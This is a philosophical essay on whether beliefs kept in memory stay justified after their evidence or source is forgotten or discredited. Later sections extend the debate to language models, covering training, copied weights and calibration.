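Feldman and Conee accept that Sally doesn't know that broccoli is healthy if she read it in the tabloid, but they think Goldman is wrong to conclude that her belief is unjustified. A belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In one of their examples, Smith has excellent reasons to think that his colleague Jones owns a Ford, and concludes that someone in the office does. Jones is only pretending, but somebody else in the office happens to own one. Smith's belief is reasonable but true only by luck, which philosophers call a Gettier case. Feldman and Conee think Sally is in the same position, since she reasonably believes she learned about broccoli from a good source and is right about broccoli by accident.

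One objection to Goldman's view compares two beliefs. Suppose Sally read in an unreliable tabloid that broccoli is healthy and in a reliable newspaper that peas are healthy. She still believes both claims but has forgotten where she read them, and she correctly thinks that she nearly always gets such beliefs from trustworthy sources. Goldman's view implies that only her belief about peas is justified. According to the objection, however, it would be completely unreasonable for her to give up one belief and keep the other.

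This is a good argument about what Sally should do. Goldman could reply that justification depends on more than what looks reasonable to the believer, and that a belief from the tabloid is worse even if Sally can't tell. But then Sally can no longer use justification to decide which belief to keep.

Internalists disagree about which parts of the mind can justify a belief. Feldman and Conee distinguish their own view, mentalism, from accessibilism, which limits justification to things the person has some special access to, for instance through introspection or reflection. The difference matters for people who retain a trace of a source that they can't report. If Sally still has a memory of the newspaper but no amount of reflection would bring it back, a mentalist could count it in her favour but an accessibilist couldn't. If the trace is completely gone, neither can use it.

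Internalists have more difficulty explaining what justifies a belief when the person isn't thinking about it, because there is no vivid recollection to appeal to. In 2011 Conee and Feldman proposed that a disposition to recall something as known can justify a stored belief. On their view, people have this disposition towards anything they have learned and not forgotten. The engineer has it even when she is at lunch and not thinking about the torque, because if someone asked her for the value, she would recall 85 as something she knows.

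Goldman objected to an earlier version of this idea using the example of a train passenger who has just woken up but hasn't opened his eyes. The passenger is disposed to see the landscape as soon as he opens them, but he isn't yet justified in believing anything about its details. Feldman and Conee answer that the passenger has only the potential to acquire evidence, while people with stored memories already have it.

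Frise's survey reports that McGrath and Thomas Senor ask why a disposition to recall something should be evidence that it is true. McGrath also argues that, in some cases of forgetting, the proposal would justify beliefs that seem unjustified. Frise adds that it is often unclear whether someone has the disposition, and that people can be disposed to recall a claim when they should suspend judgement about it.

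### Memory as a source of new justification

Jennifer Lackey argues that memory can create justification as well as preserve it. Suppose the engineer walks through a workshop while thinking about something else. That evening a colleague asks whether the red warning lamp was on, and she remembers that it was. She had no belief about the lamp when she saw it, so her memory could not have preserved a justified one. But the belief she now forms from memory seems justified.

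Anti-generativists think this overstates memory's role. Sven Bernecker distinguishes having justification for a belief from holding a justified belief. Seeing the lamp already gave the engineer justification for believing that it was on, even though she didn't form the belief until the evening. Kourken Michaelian makes the related point that her memory had stored the information all along.

Michaelian nevertheless thinks that memory can also justify beliefs in content that was never stored. Psychologists now generally hold that remembering an event involves constructing content rather than retrieving an unchanged record of it. If this construction is reliable, as Michaelian argues, a reliabilist should accept that it can justify the resulting beliefs. Bernecker and Thomas Grundmann suggest that even losing detail can help. Someone who forms an overly specific belief in an unreliable way may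 later remember only a vaguer version, which is more likely to be true.

These cases make preservationism less complete, because it doesn't cover beliefs that memory constructs. They don't refute it, because it is compatible with memory also creating justification.

### Forgetting a reason for doubt

If forgetting good evidence leaves a belief justified, forgetting a reason for doubt might make an unjustified belief justified. This is the problem of forgotten defeat. It arises when someone believes a claim despite having a good reason not to and then forgets the reason, or when someone forms a belief for no good reason and forgets having done so. The students in the sleeper-effect experiments were in a similar position when they stopped connecting a message with its untrustworthy speaker.

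Many philosophers find it absurd that a belief could improve in this way. Alexander Jackson summarizes the objection as "garbage in, garbage out". Senor argues that a belief shouldn't become justified merely because someone has kept it. He also argues from parity that if forgetting one's evidence doesn't make a belief less justified, forgetting one's doubts shouldn't make it more justified. Fabrice Teroni adds that seeming to remember a claim explains why a person is inclined to think it true, but doesn't show that they are justified in thinking so.

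Preservationism seems to avoid the problem because it applies only to beliefs that were justified at the start, which is one reason for its popularity. Goldman's reliabilism has the same advantage, since it doesn't guarantee that a belief that was unjustified when stored will be justified when recalled. But Frise argued in 2021 that reliabilism doesn't avoid the problem in every case. Suppose Sally has an old, unjustified belief about broccoli, and her memory also reliably reconstructs the same claim from other things she has learned. The reconstruction is now a second cause of her belief, and because it is reliable, reliabilism implies that the belief has become justified, whatever its origin.

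Conservatives and time-slice theorists accept that forgetting a reason for doubt can leave a belief justified, and they have replied to the charge that this is absurd. Richard Feldman and McGrath point out that a person who has forgotten every reason against a belief has no reason to stop believing it, and that changing her mind for no reason would look irrational. Feldman and Conee add that forgetting doesn't create any justification for Sally's belief. She already had a general reason to trust what she remembers, because she knows that she is normally careful about sources. Her memory of the tabloid defeated this reason only until she forgot the tabloid. They note that Sally would be much less reasonable if she still remembered that the source was bad and believed the claim anyway.

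Lackey rejects the appeal to parity because forgetting evidence and forgetting defeaters can have different effects. She also describes cases in which the forgotten doubt was misleading. Suppose a colleague wrongly tells the engineer that her handbook is a forgery, and the engineer later forgets this but keeps her original justification for the figure. Her belief then seems justified again. Senor agrees but denies that memory has created new justification. In his view, memory preserved a prima facie justification throughout, and the doubt temporarily suppressed it.

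Senor's reply works for the engineer because her belief had a good source. It doesn't help with beliefs that never had one, which is where Jackson's slogan is most persuasive. Sinan Dogramaci tries to explain why people shouldn't criticise even these beliefs. On his account, we call beliefs unjustified to encourage people to become trustworthy informants. Someone who has forgotten how a belief began can't correct it in response, so the criticism is pointless.

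The internalist reply depends heavily on what Sally knows about herself. If she is right that she rarely believes tabloids, she can sensibly trust a memory whose source she has forgotten. But if she guesses the source from how plausible the claim seems, as people tend to, she will overestimate how many of her beliefs came from good sources. Her trust in herself may still be reasonable if she doesn't know about this bias, but it is weaker evidence for anyone who does.

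### A twin with no past

Frise raises three dilemmas for preservationists. One concerns a person who learns that a forgotten textbook was full of errors. Another begins with Smith, who formed a justified belief a few weeks ago and has since forgotten all the evidence for it. At noon today, a twin comes into existence whose experiences, beliefs and dispositions are exactly like Smith's, but whose apparent memories are all misleading.

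Preservationism implies that Smith's belief is justified but implies nothing about the twin, whose belief has no past, so preservationists have to decide what to add to their theory to cover the twin.

They could deny that the twin's belief is justified, but it seems unfair to treat the two men differently when they have the same evidence and would reason in the same way. Stewart Cohen raised a similar objection to reliabilism in 1984, known as the new evil demon problem. The victim of a demon who feeds him false experiences seems just as justified as an ordinary person with the same experiences, even though his beliefs are unreliable.

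Some externalists accept that deceived people lack justification, but Frise doesn't think this helps. We can suppose that whatever created the twin gives people mostly true beliefs about the past, and that the twin is an unlucky exception. His beliefs then come from a reliable process. Preservationists also can't blame his history, as Goldman does with Sally and the tabloid, because he has none and so has made no mistake. A preservationist could answer that justification requires a good history, and that having none is as bad as having a poor one. This is consistent, but it assumes what time-slice theorists deny.

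Preservationists could instead claim that the twin has no stored beliefs. Huemer holds that a belief can be stored only if the person has consciously held it, and the twin has not had a chance to do so. Frise replies that memory routinely alters what it stores, so if we believe most of what is in our memories, we believe many things we have never consciously considered in that exact form.

The remaining option is to accept that the twin's belief is justified. This fits most people's intuitions, but preservationists then need another principle to explain it. They could adopt one from a version of reliabilism designed to handle deceived subjects, but they would also take on any problems that version has. Conee and Feldman's view explains both cases with one principle, because Smith and his twin are equally disposed to recall the claim as known. Frise doesn't endorse their view, but argues that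 one principle covering both men is better than two.

Conservatives face another difficulty, which Frise's survey illustrates with a similar pair, Ric and Vic. A demon creates Vic as an exact mental copy of Ric. When Vic first exists, he has no earlier beliefs, so conservatism can't explain why any of his stored beliefs are justified. A moment later it can, because he has now held them for a moment, even though nothing in his mind need have changed.

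Preservationism could still be true despite the twin, because a good history could be one way for a belief to be justified and the twin's belief could be justified in another. But preservationists can no longer claim to have solved the problem of forgotten evidence with one simple principle. How much that matters depends on whether Conee and Feldman's alternative can be defended against the objections to it.

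Frise's other dilemma concerns failed recall. Suppose three engineers formed the same justified belief about the bolt's torque and have retained it equally well. When a colleague asks for the torque, one recalls it at once and vividly, and another recalls it only dimly. The third still has the belief stored in memory but can't recall it at all, and doesn't even feel that it's on the tip of her tongue.

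If failing to recall the figure doesn't make the third engineer less justified, she seems to be as justified as the engineer who remembers it vividly. But the engineer who remembers it dimly is less justified, because people are right to be less confident in what they recall with difficulty. It follows that someone who can't recall the figure is more justified than someone who recalls it dimly, which is hard to believe.

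Preservationists may therefore prefer to accept that drawing a blank reduces justification, but they need to explain why. Drawing a blank isn't evidence that the figure is wrong, and it doesn't show that the original source was bad. Frise thinks the most promising explanation is that it gives her reason to doubt that she is disposed to recall the figure. That explanation makes sense only if a justified memory belief requires such a disposition. Preservationists would then be relying on the same disposition as Conee and Feldman, while also requiring the belief to have a good history. They might prefer to question the comparison with dim recall. Most people who can't think of a name remember it a minute later, and Frise accepts that a single failure of this kind needn't seem important.

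### Reading one's own diary

Barnett argues in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* that remembering a conclusion without the reasons for it is ordinarily not a matter of trusting an earlier self as one might trust another person, though it seems to be. In one example, a detective concludes from some clues that Professor Plum committed a murder, and later tells the chief of police without going over the clues again. The chief has to decide whether the detective is reliable, but the detective doesn't need to ask this about himself because his belief is still based on the clues. If he forgets the whole case and years later finds an old diary in which he named Plum as the murderer, he has to decide whether his earlier self was reliable, just as the chief did.

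Barnett begins with testimony. Suppose Sherlock, who is reliable, tells you that $p$, and Clouseau, who is not, tells you that $q$. You have no evidence that either is more reliable than the other. Some philosophers think that a speaker's justification passes to the listener, so that you should believe Sherlock but not Clouseau. Write $O$ for "you ought", $B$ for "believe" and $W$ for "withhold belief from". If you ought not to believe a claim you are considering, you ought to withhold belief from it, so this view implies

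$$O(Bp) \wedge O(\neg Bq) \;\Rightarrow\; O(Bp) \wedge O(Wq) \;\Rightarrow\; O(Bp \wedge Wq)$$

But believing one man and not the other would be irrational, since you have no reason to treat them differently. Your two beliefs must therefore be justified to the same degree.

Barnett offers a counterexample to the idea that memory is like a diary. A person comes to believe $p$ for good reasons on Monday and $q$ for bad reasons on Tuesday. On Wednesday she recalls both conclusions without thinking about her reasons, though she hasn't forgotten those reasons. If memory were like a diary, the two beliefs would now be equally justified. Barnett thinks that her belief in $q$ is still unjustified. It would not be irrational for her to give up $q$ and keep $p$, because her bad reasons for $q$ are still available to her.

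Barnett explains the difference between memory and a diary by what a belief is based on. Reasons justify a belief only if the person holds it for those reasons. Memory normally preserves them even while the person thinks about something else, but a diary supplies a new reason, which is that the diary contains the claim. Where the boundary falls therefore depends partly on what counts as part of a person's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a man with severe memory loss who constantly relies on a notebook literally has beliefs stored in it. Barnett thinks that if they are right, the reasons for those beliefs can be in the notebook too.

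Barnett defends preservation only for cases in which the person has forgotten nothing, and leaves open whether a belief stays justified once its evidence is forgotten. But the argument about Sherlock and Clouseau seems to apply directly to Sally's beliefs about peas and broccoli. She no longer has the reasons that would let her give up one belief and keep the other, so it is hard to see how only one of them could be justified. This favours Feldman and Conee over Goldman, though not decisively, because Sally has believed both claims continuously, whereas the detective lost his belief and formed it again from the diary. Barnett also warns that the premise that a person can always justifiably take some attitude towards a claim is harder to apply to forgotten evidence than Feldman assumes.

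Goldman could still reply that beliefs can be justified to different degrees even when it would be irrational to treat them differently. Barnett considers this reply in the case of testimony and finds it awkward for externalists. Nearly all of them accept that a belief from a reliable source is unjustified if the believer has strong reason to think the source unreliable, so they already let the believer's perspective limit what she is justified in believing.

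## Does the defence of forgotten sources apply to a language model?

According to preservationism, a belief in memory stays justified if it was justified when the person formed it. The engineer's belief about the bolt was justified when she read the handbook, so the theory applies to her. It applies to a language model only if something similarly justified the model's stored fact at the start. That justification might come from the model's training on the handbook, or from the reasons the handbook's author had for printing 85. If neither counts as justification, preservationism implies nothing about the model.

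Frise observes that the epistemology of memory has been about human memory, so judging models requires applying theories built for people. Philosophers who write about models have often asked instead whether models know anything at all. When Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 professional philosophers in 2024, 54 percent said that current models don't know things and 11 percent said that they do. When asked whether a model could know things in theory, 33 percent said no and 24 percent said yes. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that models can acquire tacit knowledge as Martin Davies defines it, although Davies denies that neural networks can. If Budding is right, a stored fact may help explain a model's answers but could still be unjustified.

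### The moment of training

When the engineer read the page, she understood a claim, had some reason to trust the book and accepted what it said. Training a language model on the same page involves no comparable event, because the program only adjusts the weights to make the page's tokens more likely, and it applies the same rule to a prank post.

A single reading may not be enough to create a stored fact. In the toy example, ten readings of the handbook and two of forum posts brought the weight to 0.72, but the model didn't acquire the fact at any one of those twelve readings. Under preservationism, a belief's justification depends on whether it was justified when it was formed, but this fact formed gradually and partly from bad documents.

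A defender of the model could reply that people also learn a great deal without weighing evidence. Frise reports David Annis's argument that a child's mind may be too unsophisticated to explain why some of her beliefs are justified, so the explanation must lie in her past. If unreflective learning can justify a child's beliefs, it seems unfair to rule out training as a source of justification just because it is unreflective.

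The defence applies to a language model only if training responds to how good its sources are. The evidence is mixed. Models learned more from definitions marked with a tag that had proved reliable, but warnings that a story was false hardly reduced their belief in it. A person who believed a story despite reading such a warning would not be justified, so their memory would have no justification to preserve.

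Some training does respond to whether an answer is right, as when developers reward a model for code that passes tests or proofs that a checker accepts. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that mistakes then change the model, but only on matters the checker covers and only while the checker is running. A model trained this way has a better claim to have once been justified about arithmetic than about torque values, which it would normally have learned by predicting text.

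### What training does with truths and falsehoods

Reliabilists judge the process that produced the claim, so they don't need to find a moment when the model accepted it. Goldman's test for memory is whether it tends to return truths when given truths. A finished model's storage easily passes this test because its weights don't change from one question to the next, but it is less obvious whether training passes.

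Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on worked solutions to mathematical problems, half of them right and half wrong. The test was how much probability the models gave to the right solution, compared with all the wrong ones that the program generating the errors could have written:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{right}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

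Many earlier studies compared the correct answer with only one wrong answer. This overstates the model's accuracy when errors can take many forms, because each form receives only part of the probability of an error. With Krestnikov's measure, a model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score about 50 percent. The table gives results for new problems, including results for models trained on only correct solutions.

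| Wrong solutions in the training text | 418 million weights | 3.08 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| Unpredictable errors | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| One false rule, applied consistently | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| Varied errors in a pattern the model can learn | 44.7% | 43.7% |

These models tended to return truths when given truths. When given a mixture, they favoured the truth slightly over scattered errors but not over a consistent false rule. The low scores in the last row are harder to interpret, because they may only mean that the models gave the right answer a lower probability. A model of similar size still gave a higher probability to the right solution than to the particular wrong one that the pattern produced.

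A model preferred solutions using the false rule more often as their share of the text grew, choosing them in 72 percent of comparisons when they made up 60 percent of the text and in 90 percent when they made up 80 percent. In a test on ordinary prose, Krestnikov changed names throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on equal amounts of the original and altered text showed no preference for the originals.

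The models did somewhat favour the truth over one false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, and Krestnikov can't explain why. They were also small and mostly learned artificial mathematics, so the figures may not apply to commercial models. Still, the results suggest that predicting text does little to remove an error that many documents share, such as a misprint that 100 web pages copy from the handbook.

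Goldman could accept all this, since memory doesn't have to correct what it receives. But his principle applies only when the inputs are justified beliefs, and the documents a model is trained on are not its beliefs. A reliabilist could instead treat training as a way of forming new beliefs, like perception. Training would then have to store mostly true claims, and whether it does depends on the text as well as the method.

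Whether the process counts as reliable also depends on how one describes it, which philosophers call the generality problem. "Learning from web text", "learning what thousands of pages repeat" and "learning a number from one table" all describe how a model might have come to answer 85, and they probably differ greatly in reliability. Reynolds gives the example of a system that looks up medical guidelines. Calling it reliable on medical questions would encourage people to trust it about a particular patient's condition, which no guideline contains.

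Reynolds proposes choosing the description by how information reaches the system and what can correct it, and doing so before looking at the results. On this approach, text-only models should do well where many documents report the same fact, and worse on obscure sources and precise quantities. A reliabilist could then count a model's belief that Paris is the capital of France as justified but doubt that its belief about the flange bolt is justified, even if both are true.

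### The author's reasons

The handbook's author may have had excellent reasons for printing 85, such as bench tests. Some philosophers think that testimony can pass a speaker's justification to a hearer, much as memory passes it to a person's later self. In *Preserving Reasons*, Longworth (2021) gives the example that he knows he was born in Sudbury because his mother knew it and told him. A hearer can also keep such knowledge after the speaker has forgotten it, so it wouldn't matter if the handbook's author no longer remembered the tests.

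Longworth distinguishes two versions of this idea. In one, the speaker's reasons support the hearer's belief even though the hearer never possesses them. This version seems easy to extend to a model, because the model wouldn't need to possess the author's reasons. But it faces Barnett's objection about Sherlock and Clouseau. If the model has nothing that favours the handbook over the prank post, believing one and doubting the other would be irrational. Someone might answer that demands of rationality don't apply to a model, but then it would be odd to call its stored facts justified.

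Longworth defends the other version, on which the hearer comes to possess the speaker's reasons by accepting what the speaker said. He thinks this remains plausible, although it can't work quite as memory does, because memory retains reasons the person already had. On his account, possessing a reason requires being in an appropriate epistemic state, so applying this version to a model would assume that a model can be in such a state, which many philosophers would deny.

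Much of the published work on models and testimony treats the model as a speaker. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, argues that accepted theories commonly rule out speaking machines as testifiers. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, explains that most accounts require a testifier to intend to communicate, and that present systems probably have no such intentions. Bell proposes reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers where the comparison is useful, without claiming that they are.

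This doesn't settle whether a model can receive testimony. The handbook's author did intend to tell readers the torque, so the doubt is only about the model as a receiver. Reynolds considers a text-trained model as both a receiver and a giver of testimony, and argues that it inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". The model doesn't trust a speaker as a normal hearer does, and it doesn't take responsibility for what it passes on.

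Reynolds nevertheless thinks that a text's history can support what a model learned from it, if people corrected the text's claims against the facts and the effects of those corrections survive training. It is not enough that the model learned from human writing, because propaganda can influence a model as strongly as careful measurements can. If the manufacturer tested its bolts and corrected earlier editions, the model's figure of 85 may owe something to that work, but it would not if the model had learned the figure from a prank post.

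This gives preservationists something close to Goldman's distinction between the newspaper and the tabloid, without requiring the model to have been justified earlier. But the condition may often fail. Suppose the manufacturer corrected the figure in a new edition while hundreds of pages still repeated the old one. Krestnikov's results on frequency suggest that the model could easily give the old figure. Some stored facts also have no author to inherit from. The model that correctly placed a man's death in Addis Ababa, apparently by associating his first name with Ethiopia, may not have learned the fact from anyone.

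### A copy that was never trained

If a model has no earlier justified state, it resembles Frise's newly created twin, who has the same beliefs as another person but no past. Copying weights produces a similar case in practice. A developer trains a model once and then runs many copies, and anyone can download a copy of an open-weight model. Each copy has the same stored facts as the original but did not go through training itself.

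On a strict reading, preservationism could apply to the original model but not to its copies. That would be strange, since the copies give the same answers with the same confidence, and the developer may have deleted the original. A preservationist could avoid this result by treating the model as the pattern of weights, whatever machine it runs on. A copy would then be the same model and share the original's history, just as two printed copies of a handbook contain the same work.

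Frise's twin has no such defence. His apparent memories are misleading, whereas the copy has its weights because someone trained the original on real documents. Copying also passes Goldman's test almost perfectly, because a truth stored in the original is still there in the copy. A reliabilist can therefore say that copying preserves whatever justification the original had. But on this view, preservation no longer depends on one believer's memory, and copying can't justify a stored fact that was unjustified in the original.

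Copies pose a harder problem for conservatives. Frise raised it with the case of Vic, the demon's copy of Ric. A copy loaded at nine o'clock has no past beliefs, yet a moment later conservatism would support all its stored facts. Conservatives can also reply that the copy is the same model as the original, which has held those facts since training.

If merely having a stored fact is a reason to keep it, a model has a reason to keep even facts that someone planted. Slocum and colleagues, for example, made a model believe that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F. McGrath's defence is that changing one's mind for no reason looks irrational. This defence is weaker for a model with fixed weights, because the model isn't deciding whether to change its mind. The developer does decide whether to change the model, but has no reason to think a claim true just because the model already contains it.

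The copy raises no special problem for a time-slice theorist. If the weights and the prompt are the same, whatever justifies the original's answer at that moment equally justifies the copy's.

### Confidence in place of recollection

A time-slice theory still has to say what in the model's present state could justify the answer. For Sally, Feldman and Conee point to her vivid recollection and to her evidence that she is usually right about such things. The nearest equivalents in a model are its confidence in an answer and its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if, for every level of confidence $c$,

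$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

Of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence, for example, 70 percent are right.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's confidence by asking it the same question 50 times and grouping answers that meant the same thing. If 35 of the 50 answers gave the torque as 85, the model's confidence in 85 would be 70 percent. The paper reports more than 650 experiments on models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights, using trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones.

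The researchers base their explanation on the training loss. If a model is 70 percent confident on a group of questions but right only 60 percent of the time, it could predict the text better by shifting some probability away from the answers it rates most likely, and training should find this easy improvement. To make that change, the model has to anticipate which answer it is likely to give before it starts writing. When the researchers trained small adapters to predict these answers, the models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

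A feeling of knowing helps people judge their memories. Frise's survey describes how people monitor the speed of recall and how sure they feel, and Kourken Michaelian argues that this monitoring is reliable enough to help justify what they remember. A base model's confidence seems to be the closest thing it has to this feeling, and could play a similar role.

However, most people use models that have had further training, and these are often overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a model with 7 billion weights and found that the base version and one trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than one also trained on preferences between answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies had tested such models only in a chat format, so they couldn't separate the effect of the training from that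 of the format. Reasoning step by step also worsened calibration on mathematics and made base models underconfident. All these models are weaker than the best ones of late 2026, whose calibration may differ.

A model's confidence can also change when it shouldn't. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested models with different kinds of evidence in the prompt. True evidence produced high confidence, but conflicting evidence produced inconsistent responses, and irrelevant evidence lowered confidence, even though it should not affect a well-founded belief.

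Even good calibration doesn't fit Feldman and Conee's theory very well. They are internalists, and whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy depends partly on facts outside it. A calibrated model need not have evidence of its own track record, as Sally does. An externalist time-slice theorist could count calibration directly toward justification, though Frise notes that this combination of views is less common. If the engineer's colleague knew that the model was right for 70 percent of the torque values it gave with 70 percent confidence, he would also have a reason to trust its answer of 85 to that degree, whatever its source.

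He would need the record for torque values in particular, because a model can be well calibrated on trivia but overconfident about torque. He would also need the model to convey its confidence. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that a system should state a claim only as firmly as its evidence warrants, and that people can hold it to this standard without deciding whether it has beliefs. A model that gives 85 in only 35 of 50 attempts fails the standard if it states the figure without qualification each time.

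Calibration helps least when the documents share a mistake. Nakkiran and colleagues expect a model to be calibrated on questions that resemble its training text, because training rewards it for matching that text. If every page that mentions the bolt repeats the handbook's misprint, the model can predict those pages perfectly by giving 85 with complete confidence. Its overall record may still be good because it gets other torque values right, so neither that record nor its confidence would show that 85 is wrong.

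## What should happen to a belief when its forgotten source turns out to be bad?

Suppose the publisher of the engineer's handbook announces that nobody ever checked its torque tables. The engineer accepts this but still believes her figure of 85, because she has forgotten where she read it. Philosophers disagree about whether forgetting the source makes it reasonable for her to keep the belief.

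Preservationists hold that memory preserves a belief's prima facie justification, so they have to explain what can take that justification away. Frise argues that they have no good explanation for cases where someone learns that a source they have forgotten was bad.

### Two readers and two textbooks

Years ago, Brown read a textbook called *United States History* that led her to believe a claim. Her belief was justified because the book gave her evidence. She still has the belief but has forgotten both the evidence and the book, and she has found no other evidence since. At noon today she discovers that *United States History* is mostly false.

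Brown has a twin with the same mind and the same past, except that the twin learned the claim from another book, *American History*. Like Brown, the twin has forgotten her source and discovers at noon that *United States History* is mostly false. Preservationism implies that the twin's belief is still justified, because the discovery has nothing to do with her evidence. Preservationists have to decide whether Brown's belief is still justified too.

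Andrew Naylor and Thomas Senor think that a discovery that undercuts forgotten evidence also defeats the justification a belief got from that evidence. This is a natural view for a preservationist, because if a belief can inherit support from forgotten evidence, it should presumably inherit the weaknesses of that evidence too.

Frise objects that Brown and her twin have the same evidence, are equally competent, and have just learned the same thing. As far as Brown can tell, the discovery has no bearing on her claim. She may fully understand that nobody should believe something just because *United States History* states it, and be ready to change her mind as soon as she sees a reason to. It is implausible that Brown loses her justification while her twin keeps it.

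Frise allows the discovery to be mistaken. Suppose both books are accurate, and the twins have read a convincing but false review of *United States History*. Brown's belief then didn't come from a worse book, so an externalist can't use the quality of the books to explain why only she should lose her justification.

It is also unclear what Brown should do instead of believing the claim. To suspend judgement, she would have to single out this claim from everything else she remembers about history, and she has no reason to. McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, gives a similar example. A family friend, Mr. X, told you in childhood that Florence Nightingale pushed for nursing reforms during the Crimean War. You have forgotten who told you, and now you learn that Mr. X is unreliable. McGrath thinks this doesn't make it rational to give up your belief about Nightingale.

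The problem would also be very common. Whenever people discovered that a source was unreliable, they would lose their justification for everything they had learned only from it. Because people remember few of their sources, they would usually not notice and would keep those beliefs without justification.

Naylor and Senor could reply that Brown is blameless but still unjustified. Similarly, someone who has never heard of the gambler's fallacy may be blameless for expecting red after a run of black, but their reasoning is still bad. McGrath considers this reply for beliefs with a bad origin and rejects it, because a person who keeps such a belief is responding correctly to everything she now has to go on. McGrath suggests that a belief's history may instead determine whether it is knowledge. If *United States History* really is mostly false, Brown probably never knew the claim, but it may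 still be rational for her to keep believing it.

### Old beliefs and new ones

Harman and McGrath think Brown's belief is still justified after the discovery. Frise says many externalists should agree, because they think a defeater works against evidence or reasons the person has. Brown no longer has the evidence that her discovery would have defeated.

Frise's first objection is that this treats old and new beliefs differently. Suppose Brown opens *United States History* again just after noon and reads a claim that is new to her. She would not be justified in believing it, because she knows the book is unreliable. But her belief in a claim she took from the same book years ago would normally still be justified. Frise calls this "grandfathering", because it resembles exempting old buildings from new safety rules. He finds it more plausible that all beliefs based only on the same discredited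 evidence have the same status, whenever the person formed them.

His second objection is that Brown's justification becomes too hard to undercut. He says that only a "higher-order defeater", as he calls it, could undercut it. This is information indicating to her that all her evidence for the claim, past and present, fails to support it. She could have this information without knowing what that evidence was.

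The less someone remembers about where she learned a claim, the more evidence it takes to undercut her belief in it, and such evidence is hard to get. Suppose Brown believes a detail about a famous scientist's life, then learns that her old history teacher was a prankster who deliberately chose a textbook full of falsehoods. She doesn't remember learning the detail from a textbook and may not even suspect that she did. She might also have heard it in another course, in a documentary or in conversation, so discrediting the textbook still leaves other possible sources.

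Frise points out that this conflicts with the idea behind the problem of forgotten defeat, that becoming more ignorant shouldn't help to justify a belief. Many preservationists raise that problem against their rivals, but if Brown's forgetting protects her belief, their own theory has a similar problem.

Preservationists could reject the idea, which Frise also finds implausible. But they would then lose an advantage they claimed over their rivals and have to admit that forgetting might make a belief justified for the first time, which preservationism can't explain. Frise suggests that forgotten evidence doesn't justify anything.

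The objection about grandfathering seems weaker than the one about ignorance. Brown treats the two claims differently because she knows that the new one comes from the bad book but doesn't know that the old one does. If she found her old lecture notes and saw where she had learned the old claim, she would have the same reason to doubt both. So the exemption depends on what she knows about the source, not on the belief's age itself. Her ignorance still protects the old belief, but only from undercutting. She can look the claim up in a better book, and if that book contradicts it, she has a reason to give it up wherever she learned it.

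### Karen's aptitude test

In *Change in View* (1986), Harman defends keeping such beliefs with the example of a student called Karen. According to a report on an aptitude test she took, she has a talent for science and music but little for history and philosophy. This is surprising because her grades have been good in history and poor in music. She decides that the report is right, that her history course must have been easy, and that she didn't work hard enough at music. Some days later, she learns that the scores in the report were somebody else's and that her own have been lost.

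Under what Harman calls the foundations theory, people should hold a belief only while they have an adequate reason for it. Karen should therefore give up everything that depended on the report, including her conclusion that the history course was easy. Harman prefers the coherence theory, under which people may keep a belief unless they have a special reason to give it up. Under this theory, Karen should stop believing the report but may keep her other conclusions because they still fit together: an easy course would explain how someone with little talent for history got a good grade.

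Harman doesn't let Karen ignore what she knows about her reasons, although his view can seem too generous to her, since she would never have reached these conclusions without a stranger's test scores. In a review of the book, Richard Feldman (1989) says Harman's rule requires people to abandon a belief only when they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good. Karen should therefore give up her conclusion that the history course was easy if she realises that she believes it only because of the report, but she may keep it if she has lost track of the connection. The same rule lets Brown keep her belief, because she doesn't connect it with the textbook.

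Harman's main argument against the foundations theory is that people would have to remember the original reasons for all their beliefs, and many intermediate steps. Since people don't remember these, the theory would require them to abandon most of what they believe. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, quotes Harman's advice that people should "not clutter one's mind with a lot of unimportant matters". Harman also cites experiments on belief perseverance as evidence that people don't track what their beliefs depend on.

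Peter Gärdenfors, who developed a formal theory of belief change, makes a similar argument. According to Doyle's *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992), Gärdenfors thinks keeping track of sources is extremely demanding and seldom useful, because people rarely have to withdraw the justification for a belief. If very few of the engineer's handbooks ever turn out to be bad, recording where she found every figure may be wasted effort.

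### Is it worth keeping the records?

Doyle, a computer scientist who built a program that records the reasons for its conclusions, replies that Gärdenfors never measured the burden of recording reasons or compared it with that of his own theory, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant a person should be to give them up. For the ranking to reflect which beliefs support which others, somebody has to update it whenever the reasons change, and Doyle argues that this may be at least as burdensome as recording the reasons.

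Doyle also thinks the two theories are more compatible than Harman suggests. A person who keeps records can still hold a belief by default, by counting the lack of a direct challenge as a reason to hold it. Nor does she have to consult her records all the time. The engineer could go on trusting her figures without thinking about their sources and check her notes only when a publisher recalls a book.

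According to Millgram, the clutter argument shows only that tracking reasons is hard for people, since a computer can do it easily. When a program deletes a claim, it can follow the links to everything the claim supported and delete whatever has no other support. Checking how well a large system of beliefs fits together is probably much harder, even for a computer. If so, Harman's preferred theory is the more demanding one, although Harman defines coherence too vaguely for Millgram to be certain.

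Millgram adds that arguments like Harman's often make sense for someone designing a mind but not for someone who already has one. Unlike a designer, the engineer can't choose a larger memory. The burden of remembering sources may therefore excuse the engineer for forgetting the handbook, but it doesn't justify building a machine without records of its sources if it could easily store them.

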